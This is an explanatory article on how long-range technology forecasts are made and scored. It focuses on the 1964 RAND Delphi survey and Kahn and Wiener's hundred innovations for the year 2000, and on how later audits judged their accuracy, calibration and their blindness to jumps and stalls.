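# How well past long-range technology forecasts anticipated discontinuous change

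## How long-range technology forecasts are made and judged

Technology forecasting means estimating which machines, materials and techniques will appear, when they will arrive, how well they will perform and how widely people will adopt them. A long-range forecast looks ten or more years ahead. Governments, armies, companies and independent writers produced many such forecasts between the 1950s and the 1980s, and most of the target dates have now passed. Later researchers have therefore been able to carry out audits, which are systematic checks of a set of forecasts against what happened. The audits mostly report how often forecasters were right. It is harder to tell from the same record whether forecasters anticipated discontinuous changes, the ones that no trend of their day pointed to, partly because of how people made the forecasts and partly because of how others have scored them.

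### The methods and where they came from

Modern technology forecasting began with military planning. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a 2010 chapter, traces it to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 survey for the US Army Air Forces by a committee under Theodore von Kármán. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, opened three years later. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, an early RAND study in 1951 used a questionnaire to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to Johnston, in *Historical Review of the Development of Future-Oriented Technology Analysis*, the Defense Department of the 1950s wanted a reliable way to get a consensus from a large and varied group of experts, which led to the Delphi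 survey. It also wanted to test policies in simulated futures, which led to scenario planning.

Civilian demand for forecasting followed in the 1960s. The sociologist Daniel Bell attributed it to economic growth, arguing that every society had now committed itself to raising living standards and therefore to planning. By 1966 government and industry leaders were increasingly using the term "technological forecasting", but *Technological Forecasting in Perspective*, a paper from that year, found little agreement on what it meant. Companies took up forecasting in large numbers after the oil crisis of the 1970s. Johnston reports that by the early 1980s almost half of the thousand largest US industrial companies used forecasting techniques, especially aerospace, chemical and petroleum firms that planned more than ten years ahead.

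The simplest method is to ask one knowledgeable person, which forecasters call a "genius forecast". Its quality depends on that person's biases. A committee dilutes individual biases, but a forceful member can sway the others, and groups that talk face to face tend to conform. RAND designed the Delphi survey to avoid these group pressures. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts may revise their answers. The cycle repeats until the answers settle or the organisers reach a set number of rounds. The group's forecast is usually the median answer.

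*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that a wide initial spread of answers in a Delphi exercise usually narrowed with every round. This convergence does not make the answers accurate, and it may even hurt forecasts of discontinuous change. If nine experts expect a device in 2000 and one expects it in 1975, the median is 2000 no matter what the tenth expert knows. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), published by RAND, which had invented the technique, severely criticized it as unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

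Trend extrapolation tries to avoid relying on opinion by projecting the past rate of change of a measured quantity, such as the processing power of computers, into the future. Some versions fit an S-shaped curve, on the assumption that a technology spreads slowly, then fast, then levels off as its market fills. The approach depends on the forces behind the trend staying roughly the same. Models link several quantities by equations, so that a change in population, for example, affects food and energy. Computers can solve very large sets of such equations, but nobody has a theory of social and economic change to put into them. The National Academies chapter advises paying more attention to how a model responds to different assumptions than to any single result.

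Scenarios are stories about alternative futures. Herman Kahn, who developed them at RAND before founding the Hudson Institute, often started from a "surprise-free" future and then explored departures from it, though he knew that a future without surprises was unlikely. Scenarios leave more room for discontinuity than the other methods do, but their accuracy is hard to judge. In 1971, General Electric wrote four scenarios for the world of 1980. Because these were alternatives to each other, anyone who scored each one as a prediction would be certain to find failures.

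### Jumps, stalls and new kinds of technology

A discontinuity here is a change that one would not have expected from extrapolating existing trends. One kind is a jump, in which progress on a measured trend is far faster than before. Explosives are the standard example. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that over about a thousand years chemists had moved from explosives half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to ones twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate of two doublings in a thousand years, that increase would have taken more than five thousand years.

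Grace measures jumps in years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which includes Grace's essay, calls a jump worth 10 to 100 years "moderate" and anything above that "large". Across 38 trends, it found ten events that produced large jumps clearly outside the past pattern. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this count doesn't show how common such events are.

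The measure also depends on which curve is assumed for past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was some 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. Grace points out that warship sizes had been growing along a steeper curve, on which the same ship is only 11 to 13 years early. A jump can also be foreseeable. Intercontinental missiles cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, a huge break from the trend for aircraft. But someone watching rockets would have seen their speed and range climbing steadily towards what was needed to cross an ocean.

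A stall occurs when a long-running trend slows sharply or stops. Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Forecasters have sometimes predicted a stall. A study that Royal Dutch Shell began in 1967 concluded that the oil industry could not keep expanding year after year, and the company's 1971 scenarios identified a coming scarcity and price rise.

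The remaining form is a new kind of technology, a capability or use that no existing trend covered when the forecaster was writing. According to the National Academies, early forecasts for the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet misjudged the market because forecasters did not imagine how falling prices would combine with network effects (each new user makes the network more valuable to the rest). Plotting computer prices would not have shown how people would use computers at home.

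### False alarms and omissions

Any forecast of an event can go wrong in two ways. The predicted change may not happen by the stated date (a false alarm), or an important change may happen that was not in the forecast (an omission). Weather services routinely handle both with a table of four outcomes, like the one for flood warnings in Newcastle University's *Contingency Table*.

The same table works for technology forecasts. Suppose a forecaster in 1970 lists ten new technologies expected by 2000. Six arrive and four do not. A historian later lists the twenty most important new technologies of those thirty years, including the forecaster's six.

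| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | Hits: 6 | False alarms: 4 |
| **Not forecast** | Omissions: 14 | Correct negatives: nobody can count them |

The hit rate, as audits of technology forecasts generally use the idea, is hits divided by all forecasts: 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. The share of important changes that the forecaster foresaw is hits divided by everything that happened: 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent. Had the historian's list contained only eight technologies, the forecaster would have foreseen 75 per cent of them, and the hit rate would still be 60. (Meteorologists use the words differently. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (2018) gives the name "hit rate" to the share of events that forecasters foresaw.)

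A forecaster can also improve the hit rate by accepting more omissions. Suppose our forecaster had cautiously struck out the five boldest entries, of which four would have failed and one come true. The hit rate would rise to 100 per cent, and the omissions would rise from 14 to 15. One would expect most of the discontinuities to be among the bold entries, so a scoring system based only on hits and false alarms rewards forecasters for leaving them out.

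Almost every audit of past forecasts leaves out the technologies that forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked 81 statements about the weapons of 2020 and admitted that they had not counted such misses. They thought this was perhaps a "far more profound limitation" than the difficulty of judging vague statements, and just as serious in practice, because an army that fails to foresee a weapon may meet it in an enemy's hands. Misses are hard to count because nobody keeps a neutral register of important technologies. A historian would have to draw up the list, and different historians would choose different technologies.

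### Scoring rules

Even hits and false alarms need a rule, and the audits have used three quite different ones.

A panel can rate each forecast. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright did this in 2002 with a hundred predictions for the year 2000. Eight experts from industry and universities marked every prediction on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "Bingo", 2 "Okay", 3 "Not Yet" and 5 "What?". A prediction counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. A prediction could therefore pass even if half the panel thought it had not come true, since four marks of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" average exactly 2. The judges agreed well on plain statements, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, but poorly on ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

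Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, judged forecasts by dates rather than opinion. A forecast counted as right if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. For a 1990 forecast about 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003, three years either side. For a thirty-year forecast, the margin was nine years either side. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within that range. An event that came too early counted as a failure, as did one that never came, so a forecaster who named the right technology but underestimated its speed got no credit. This loses information that matters for studying discontinuous change, though Mullins also recorded the size and direction of each error in years.

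Kott and Perconti judged forecasts by whether the technology was ready by 2020. They counted a forecast as entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country had by then built the system and qualified it through tests, or offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. The tests correspond to step 8 of the Pentagon's nine-step scale of technical readiness. Kott and Perconti did not require step 9, successful use on real missions, because that depends on whether a war breaks out. Their judges could give partial credit, for instance when a system performed one of two predicted functions.

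This last rule is the most generous to forecasters in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to want the technology. For example, Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars will exist by 2010 as fulfilled, since engineers had built some by then, but counts a forecast that they will be commonplace by 2010 as unfulfilled. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these questions the auditor asked, and comparing rates across audits with different rules is risky.

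### Confidence and calibration

None of the three rules accounts for how sure the forecaster was. Calibration does, because it is the match between stated confidence and the share of forecasts that come true. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes a hundred statements with 90 per cent confidence, about ninety come true. Most people are overconfident. In the older experiments that Muehlhauser cites, untrained people who said they were 90 per cent sure of their answers to medium or hard general-knowledge questions tended to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who wrote the hundred predictions that Albright's panel rated, appear to have been far more overconfident.

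Stated probabilities would be especially useful for discontinuities, which usually look unlikely beforehand. If a forecaster gives each of twenty possible breakthroughs a 5 per cent chance and about one of them happens, the forecasting was good, but an auditor who can only mark statements right or wrong has no way to recognise that.

### Obstacles to learning from old forecasts

Three years later, Muehlhauser returned to the subject with a broader question for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was how far anyone can trust long-range forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) concludes that we can learn little from the historical record, and gives seven reasons.

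The first difficulty in judging old forecasts is vague wording. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but two fair-minded judges could put the date decades apart, depending on how accurate they think a reliable forecast must be. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 can simply be checked against population figures. Precise forecasts can still be hard to judge when the evidence is missing. For a 1967 forecast of about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over by 2000, the audit that Muehlhauser commissioned from Mullins found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted from age 15. Mullins also found forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union for years in which neither existed.

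Forecasters rarely state their confidence as a number, and without one, their calibration cannot be tested. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the forecaster was well calibrated at 50 per cent confidence but overconfident at 90. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies went back to check them. Differences in accuracy between methods are hard to interpret because no one assigned methods to questions at random. Delphi panels often faced questions about inventions that did not exist yet, while trend extrapolation needs historical data, so if the panels score worse, the reason might be their questions rather than their method.

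Muehlhauser also questioned how far results from one setting apply to another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement avoided most of these faults by using precise questions and fixed answer options, but only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due when he published it in 2005 (more results followed in 2023), and they concerned elections, growth rates and defence budgets. The doubt about applying results elsewhere matters more to a foundation deciding on grants than to a historian asking what past forecasters missed. The seven reasons do not include omissions, which matter a great deal to the historian.

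The lack of a baseline is the obstacle that bears most directly on discontinuity. Anyone can collect correct forecasts by predicting easy things. One commenter in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a forum discussion of Muehlhauser's essay, gave the example that the sun will still exist in ten years, and argued that measured accuracy depends as much on the choice of questions as on the people answering them. Muehlhauser suggests comparing experts with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or an extrapolation of the past trend. The comparison with the trend would be more revealing, because an expert can only outperform extrapolation when the trend jumps or stalls. For most of the old forecasts nobody made that comparison at the time, and for many of them nobody had the data to extrapolate from.

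## The RAND expert survey of 1964

In June 1963 RAND sent out the first questionnaires of a survey about the next fifty years. Theodore Gordon, a consultant, and Olaf Helmer, who had helped develop the Delphi survey, ran it partly to learn about the future and partly to test the method. The survey had many imitators. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper, traces much of the early impetus for futures research to the mid-1960s studies at RAND and the aerospace company TRW.

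Gordon and Helmer wrote in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs" and had to concentrate on what one could extrapolate from the present. They tried to get around this by asking the experts on science to name inventions that the world urgently needed and that might be feasible within fifty years, on the theory that necessity is the mother of invention.

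### How the panels arrived at their dates

The survey had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants, and only six were Europeans. Each panel went through four rounds about two months apart, with an average of 14 or 15 replies per round, so a typical forecast was the opinion of a fairly small group.

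The science panel's first answers produced a list of 49 possible breakthroughs. In the second round, each expert spread 100 percentage points over a series of time periods for each breakthrough, with the last period covering both "after 2013" and "never". Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each expert gave the event an even chance of having happened, and took the median of those years as the panel's forecast. They also reported the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarter of the answers. For "reliable weather forecasts", the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

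In the third round, the panel learned that it roughly agreed on ten items, and anyone who strongly differed could object. Gordon and Helmer picked 17 of the other 39 items for more questions and reworded some of them. In the last round, they showed the panel the majority view alongside the minority's reasons.

Forecasts could change greatly between rounds. The median date for the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, even though a minority argued that research had barely begun and that widespread use was at least fifty years away. Gordon and Helmer had changed the question's wording along the way, and some panel members had come and gone, so nobody can tell how much of the shift was due to persuasion. When they repeated questions to the science, automation, space and weapons panels, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles typically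 shrank by three-eighths.

The war panel gave probabilities instead of dates. By January 1964, its median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years and a 20 per cent chance within twenty-five.

Finally, Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into short descriptions of the world in 1984 and in 2000. Mullins took many of the forecasts for the later audit, and their dates, from these descriptions.

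### Eleven forecasts and their outcomes

The outcomes and verdicts below come from the appendix to Mullins's audit. The 30 per cent window runs from 1978 to 1990 for an event forecast for 1984, and from 1989 to 2010 for one forecast for 2000.

| Forecast | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great advances in anti-submarine techniques | 1984 | Achieved by 1980 | Right |
| Primitive artificial life in the laboratory | 2000 | First self-replicating synthetic cell in 2010 | Right |
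| World population of about 5.1 billion | 2000 | Reached by 1988 | Wrong (12 years early) |
| Rapid mobility changes ground warfare | 1984 | Helicopters in Vietnam from 1965 | Wrong (19 years early) |
| Regional weather control past the experimental stage | 2000 | Rain-making programme in Texas from 1971, effect disputed | Wrong (29 years early) |
| Light rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers | 1984 | Bazooka in 1942 | Wrong (42 years early) |
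| Permanent base on the Moon | 1984 | None by 2017 | Wrong |
| People land on Mars | 2000 | None by 2017 | Wrong |
| Nuclear fusion as a source of energy | 2000 | Still at the research stage in 2017 | Wrong |
| General immunization against bacterial and viral diseases | 2000 | No universal vaccine by 2018 | Wrong |
| Correction of hereditary defects by molecular engineering | 2000 | No approved treatment by 2018 | Wrong |

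The last of these came late, since regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease only in 2023. The immunization verdict is debatable, because Mullins's researchers took "general" to mean a vaccine against everything, or nearly everything, while the consensus that the science panel saw in 1964 was for extensive but not necessarily universal immunization.

The two verdicts on weather control are hard to reconcile. The researchers accepted the Texas programme as regional control past the experimental stage, whether or not it worked. But when they assessed a separate forecast that armies would be able to manipulate the weather by 2000, they required evidence that the technique worked and found no conclusive evidence.

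### One in six

Mullins checked 61 of the study's forecasts and judged about one in six to be right. The exact number is uncertain because Mullins's report gives different counts. The table that ranks the documents lists 11 successes and a rate of 16.4 per cent, but 11 out of 61 is 18 per cent. The printed rate fits 10 successes, which is the count given elsewhere for all forecasts by expert opinion. The eleventh success may be the one RAND forecast that Mullins classed as a scenario instead of expert opinion. A table in the appendix lists only 9 successes. The rate is therefore between 15 and 18 per cent.

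Only two of the 16 documents ranked lower than the RAND study. One contributed a single forecast. The other was the 1990 climate assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and its printed figures are also inconsistent (4 successes out of 15 is 27 per cent, not 6.7). The RAND study may therefore have done worse than every other document with more than one forecast.

Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the RAND experts did. The comparison is a bit unfair to the experts because it assumes that every event happens within 59 years, whereas the RAND panels were often forecasting things that might never happen.

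A fairer test uses the panels' own probabilities. Each median date was the year by which a typical expert gave the event an even chance of happening. Gordon and Helmer also asked three of the panels for the year by which they would be 90 per cent sure, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median date. An event with an even chance by 1984 should therefore have been 90 per cent likely by 2000. If the panels had been well calibrated, well over half of the events would have happened by the time of the audit, but Mullins found dates for only about 22 of the 61. Even allowing for some harsh verdicts, the experts were badly overconfident.

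### Were the experts too cautious about timing?

In the audit, however, the expert forecasts that came true did so an average of 6.3 years before the predicted date. This might suggest that the experts underestimated the speed of change.

However, this average covers only 19 events, since Mullins could not calculate a timing error for events that had not happened. It also leaves out three extreme cases: the rocket weapon, regional weather control and automatic translation, which came 25 years late. Including them makes the average 7.5 years early. The other 39 forecasts had not come true when the researchers checked, in most cases in 2016 or later, though nearly all were for 2000 or before. Counting each of these as only 16 years late makes the average for all 61 about 7.5 years late. The 16-year figure is generous to the experts, since the Moon base was already 33 years overdue in 2017.

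Many of the early arrivals are also doubtful evidence of caution. The population figure came early because the panel expected too few births or too many deaths, which has nothing to do with the speed of invention. The helicopters arrived one year after the study appeared. For the rocket weapon, the description of 1984 mentions only "light-weight rocket-type personnel armament", which fits the bazooka, but the weapons panel's list specified cheap, silent plastic projectiles that a soldier would light with a match and could fire singly or in groups. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misread items that seemed to exist before 1964.

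The dates cause a more general problem. Gordon and Helmer's description of 1984 listed things the world would have *by* then, including some expected much sooner, such as a worldwide system of communication satellites, for which the space panel's median date was 1968. Under Mullins's rules, "by 1984" means "in 1984", so a technology that arrived in 1970 and was in daily use in 1984 would count as a failure because it came 14 years early. This tends to make forecasts look cautious, whatever the experts believed.

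The same rule sometimes helped the panels. Artificial life counts as a success because the synthetic cell of 2010 falls just inside the window for a 2000 forecast. But in the science panel's list, ordered by median date, artificial life is between fusion power (1986) and regional weather control (1990). Measured from either date, the synthetic cell was at least twenty years late and well outside the window.

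### Programmes that stopped and a trend that did not

The space panel forecast the Moon landing correctly. Its list puts a manned landing and return between items dated 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. But the forecast looked only five or six years ahead and concerned a project NASA had already begun. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel agreed remarkably closely about the next 15 years, and attributed this to the "rather firm timetable" that the specialists expected to keep.

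There was no such timetable after the Moon landing, and the panel seems to have assumed that progress would continue at much the same pace. Instead it stalled, and astronauts last landed on the Moon in 1972. At least nine of the failures in Mullins's appendix concern space. The failed forecasts for 1984 include the Moon base, manned flights past Mars and Venus, laboratories in deep space and a nuclear rocket engine. Those for 2000 include the Mars landing, permanent unmanned stations on Mars, the mining of rocket fuel on the Moon, and commercial passenger rockets between points on Earth. Nearly all of these forecasts depended on continued funding for a large programme of exploration, and a panel of space specialists was not well placed to judge whether taxpayers would provide it.

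The panels were similarly confident about weather control and medicine. Rain-making was an active field, and the science panel expected that by 1990 people would be able to change a region's weather substantially at an acceptable cost. A minority objected that such methods could not affect the basic large-scale weather patterns. In medicine, the population panel largely took further advances for granted. The science panel's median dates were 1994 for general immunization and 2000 for the correction of some hereditary defects. Research in these fields continued, so a lack of money is a less likely explanation for the missed forecasts. The problems were harder than the experts thought.

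Some experts in the survey relied on a trend that later stopped, but those who forecast population made the opposite mistake. They expected growth to level off, mainly through birth control, and Gordon and Helmer pointed out that the middle half of their forecasts lay entirely below a simple extrapolation of past growth. The median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion, and the actual population was over 6 billion. For 2100 the study suggested about 8 billion, which the world passed in 2022.

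### What the procedure filtered out

The panels had many bold ideas. The science panel's final list includes telepathy as a means of communication, the control of gravity, and the breeding of intelligent animals for simple labour, with a median date of 2020 for the animals. The weapons panel considered recruiting enemy populations by mass hypnosis.

Some much better ideas were lost during the survey. In the second round, the automation panel's list of possible developments included personal pocket-sized high-speed computers and a permanent telephone number for each individual, but neither is among the 25 items in the panel's final results. Someone in 1963 had thought of two central features of the mobile phone, a technology that few forecasters of the period are supposed to have imagined. Anyone who reads only the published forecasts would count these features as omissions, though it would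 be more accurate to say that an individual foresaw them and the group did not keep them.

Gordon and Helmer partly recognised that medians could obscure the views of the "far-out predictor". They argued that the method gives dissenters a chance to persuade the others, but conceded that in practice they had not pressed hard enough for the minority's reasons. They thought they might have kept some items that they rejected early if they had pressed harder. They also regretted that perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous and that many experts had answered questions outside their own field.

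### Later judgements

Helmer soon put less weight on the forecasts themselves. *Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967) presented forecasts for the year 2000 only to illustrate a discussion of how forecasting shapes society. Ten years later, *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* noted a slight disenchantment with the field and argued that a forecast should be judged by whether it helps planners distinguish genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty, rather than by how much uncertainty it contains.

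This standard is reasonable, and the RAND survey also does poorly by it. A planner would naturally have looked to the quartiles to judge the uncertainty. They were 1980 and 2000 for fusion power, and 1983 and 2000 for general immunization. In both cases, three-quarters of the panel thought the event at least as likely as not to happen by the end of the century. A planner would have concluded that only the decade of arrival was in doubt, when the real doubt was whether the technology would arrive in the twentieth century at all.

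## Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967, three years after the RAND survey, many of whose forecasts were also for 2000. Kahn became well known in the 1950s as a strategist of nuclear war and turned to the long-term future in the mid-1960s. The book brought together five years of work at the Hudson Institute, which had a staff of at least 80. According to Muehlhauser, Kahn's biographer called it the most important single work in futurology. It contains scenarios, projections of population and wealth, and a five-page list of a hundred technical innovations, which later researchers found the easiest part to check.

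### The three lists

Kahn and Wiener described the hundred innovations as "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. Some entries are short and plain, such as "pervasive business use of computers", but others combine several forecasts. The first entry covers lasers and masers (the microwave equivalent of lasers) and names eight uses, from cutting and welding to power transmission and weapons. Anyone scoring it has to decide how many of the eight uses must have been realized for the forecast to count as correct.

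Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation one could find a "responsible opinion" that it would very probably arrive before 2000, and usually long before. They did not poll a panel, and their test was much weaker than RAND's, which took the median of a panel's answers. An innovation could get onto their list if one credible expert was enthusiastic, even if most others in the field thought it hopeless. Kahn and Wiener added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates."

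Two shorter lists followed, one of 25 "less likely but important possibilities", including practical fusion power, room-temperature superconductors and "true" artificial intelligence, and one of ten far-out ideas, such as antigravity and interstellar travel. On fusion, at least, Kahn and Wiener were more cautious than RAND's science panel, whose median forecast for it was 1986.

### Albright's panel

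Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported the best-known audit of the hundred innovations. Eight experts rated each entry from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 4 ("Oops") meaning just wrong. An entry passed if its average was 2 or lower, and about 45 did.

The cut-off favours forecasts that impressed some of the judges over ones that nearly all of them accepted as correct. A "Bingo" and an "Okay" both mean that the innovation arrived, and they differ only in how remarkable the judge found the prediction. If seven judges mark an entry "Okay" and the eighth marks it "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the entry fails. An entry with four marks of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" passes. Muehlhauser notes that averaging marks of this kind is technically improper, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result. The judges also differed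 greatly in how many entries they thought had come true.

These were the four best-rated and the four worst-rated entries:

| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Human hibernation for hours or days |
| Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
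| Multiple applications of lasers and masers | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |

Three of the four successes concern computers and communication. Among the failures, the two hibernation entries are really one mistake counted twice. The entry on nuclear explosives, like RAND's failed space forecasts, depended on a government programme. When the book appeared, the United States was testing nuclear explosions for civilian purposes under Project Plowshare, which it abandoned in the 1970s.

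Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. The Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* lists them as infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right. In each of the other fields, no more than about 50 per cent were right.

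The hundred entries were spread across nine fields, an average of about eleven per field, so changing a single verdict could move a typical field's score by about nine percentage points. The scores are therefore too coarse to rank the weaker fields against each other, but computers and communication led by a large margin. That field also raised the overall success rate. If it had accounted for twenty of the hundred entries, for example, it would have produced 16 of the 45 successes, and the success rate for the other fields would have been about 36 per cent.

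### Were visible trends the reason?

Albright attributed the difference to trends already under way in 1967, when the technologies behind computing and communication were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Greater capability allows more complex applications. Lower costs let more people experiment and contribute, which helps to keep the trend going. Someone who noticed this in 1967 could make accurate forecasts for decades ahead. The Bell Labs abstract suggests Moore's law as an example, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

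Transport had one of the clearest trends of any field, but that was not enough to make Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for it accurate. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay reviewed a version of the list they had published in the journal *Daedalus*. He pointed out that someone who lived from 1860 to 1960 would have seen cars and aeroplanes replace the horse. In 1939 most people who crossed the Atlantic went by ocean liner, and thirty years later a jet took six hours. Kahn and Wiener expected this progress to continue, with giant supersonic jets, super-helicopters and personal flying platforms. But the flight across the Atlantic was essentially the same in 1999 as in 1969. The X-15 rocket plane set a speed record in October 1967, the year their book was published, and no piloted aeroplane has flown faster since.

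Kay thought the same was true of new materials and drugs. Anyone in 1966 who had assumed that these fields would keep developing at their past pace would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only large area where such a projection would have been too low. As evidence of a wider slowdown, Kay noted that productivity in the United States had grown more slowly in the 25 years after 1970 than in the 25 years before.

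Albright could reply that the explanation requires falling costs as well as rising capability. Supersonic airliners were faster than ordinary jets but much more expensive to run, so they never met the cost condition. This answer works well for supersonic flight but less well for electricity, which had been getting cheaper for decades by 1967 as power stations became larger and more efficient. Kahn and Wiener listed several new ways of generating it, including magnetohydrodynamic power, which draws current from hot gas moving through a magnetic field. Kay found that most electricity still came from burning fossil fuels.

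Computing stood out because its trend continued, which nobody could have observed in 1967. The evidence available then did not obviously favour it. Gordon Moore had published the original version of Moore's law only two years earlier, from a few years of data, and had projected it just ten years ahead. Transport had been getting faster for more than a century, so a forecaster who trusted the trend with the longest record would have wrongly chosen transport over computing.

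Kahn and Wiener do not seem to have known which of their forecasts were safe. They put supersonic jets and business computers on the same list. If they had understood that computing had an advantage, they would probably have moved more of the transport and medical entries to the "less likely" list.

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that Kahn and Wiener may have been equally optimistic about every field. Most of their forecasts would then come true in fields that advanced very quickly and fail in fields that slowed down. Albright's scoring would strengthen this effect, because it counted an innovation that arrived early as a success. Kay says that Kahn and Wiener did not foresee the miniaturisation of computers and expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central machine. This mistake did not lower their score on an entry like "pervasive business use of computers", which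 came true more easily because computers became so small and cheap. The 80 per cent for computing therefore shows that progress there was at least as fast as they expected, but not that they understood the field particularly well.

### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

A success rate of 45 per cent would be respectable if Kahn and Wiener had considered the innovations long shots, so their confidence matters. They warned in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser doubted this disclaimer because the book has hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions.

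Muehlhauser considered two readings of the remark about agreeing with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. On the harsher reading, Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive by 2000. That would make them wrong about half of the list, which is worse than untrained people do on general-knowledge questions or pundits do when forecasting political events.

On the softer reading, Kahn and Wiener agreed with 90 to 95 of the estimates, but each estimate was only that the innovation had a "great likelihood" of arriving, which Muehlhauser suggests might mean a probability of 65 to 90 per cent. On the most lenient assumption, they agreed with 90 estimates at 65 per cent each and should have expected 58 or 59 successes from those alone. On the least lenient, they agreed with 95 at 90 per cent and should have expected about 86. They would have been overconfident in either case,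 though much less so at the lenient end. Muehlhauser admits, in favour of this reading, that many of the entries are so radical and specific that it is hard to imagine anyone being 90 per cent sure of them.

Muehlhauser nevertheless preferred the harsher reading, because Kahn and Wiener called the 25 entries on their second list substantially less likely, and explained this as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". An even-money bet has odds of 1 to 1, so a factor of five in either direction gives odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the hundred innovations must have had a probability above 83 per cent.

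The inference is ingenious, but it relies heavily on a casual phrase. Kahn and Wiener said that the second group was less likely, which could be true of the group as a whole even if its most probable entries were more probable than the least probable ones on the first list. They also admitted that they disagreed with 5 to 10 per cent of the estimates on the first list, so they presumably thought that a few of those innovations had a lower chance. A minimum of 83 per cent also fits the softer reading, since it lies within Muehlhauser's own range for a "great likelihood". The phrase about even money makes the bottom of that range hard to believe, but it does not establish that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 or more successes.

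Kahn and Wiener probably expected at least 75 of the hundred innovations to come true, the number that would result if ninety of them each had a five-in-six chance. By Albright's count, 45 did. Their "very likely" list therefore came true about as often as even-money bets would, which is how they had described the list below it.

Many of the failures followed from a single assumption, that progress in transport, energy and medicine would continue at its earlier pace. When progress slowed, dozens of entries failed together, which makes the result less damning than 55 separate misjudgements would be. But a forecaster who had taken the possibility of a general slowdown seriously would have had to give lower probabilities to many of the entries that depended on continued progress at that pace.

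### Why the scores differ

Albright's 45 per cent is one of several scores for the book. It surprised the futurist Andy Hines, who had found accuracy rates of about two-thirds for forecasts by colleagues, and he regraded the hundred entries, aiming to be strict. He found that 49 had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 were close. His result is not fully independent of Albright's, since he had worked with Albright and already knew the panel's verdict. The science journalist Kalevi Rantanen (2007) was much harsher, counting only about 20 successes. Mullins, whose audit also included the book, judged 12 of 32 forecasts to be right.

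| Scoring | Forecasts checked | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | The 100 innovations | Average mark of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45 right |
| Hines | The 100 innovations | Clearly occurred by 2000, in one person's judgement | 49 right, 25 close |
| Rantanen | The 100 innovations | Happened by 2000, with unclear cases left out | About 20 right |
| Mullins | 32 forecasts from the book | Usually, happened between 1990 and 2010 | 12 right |

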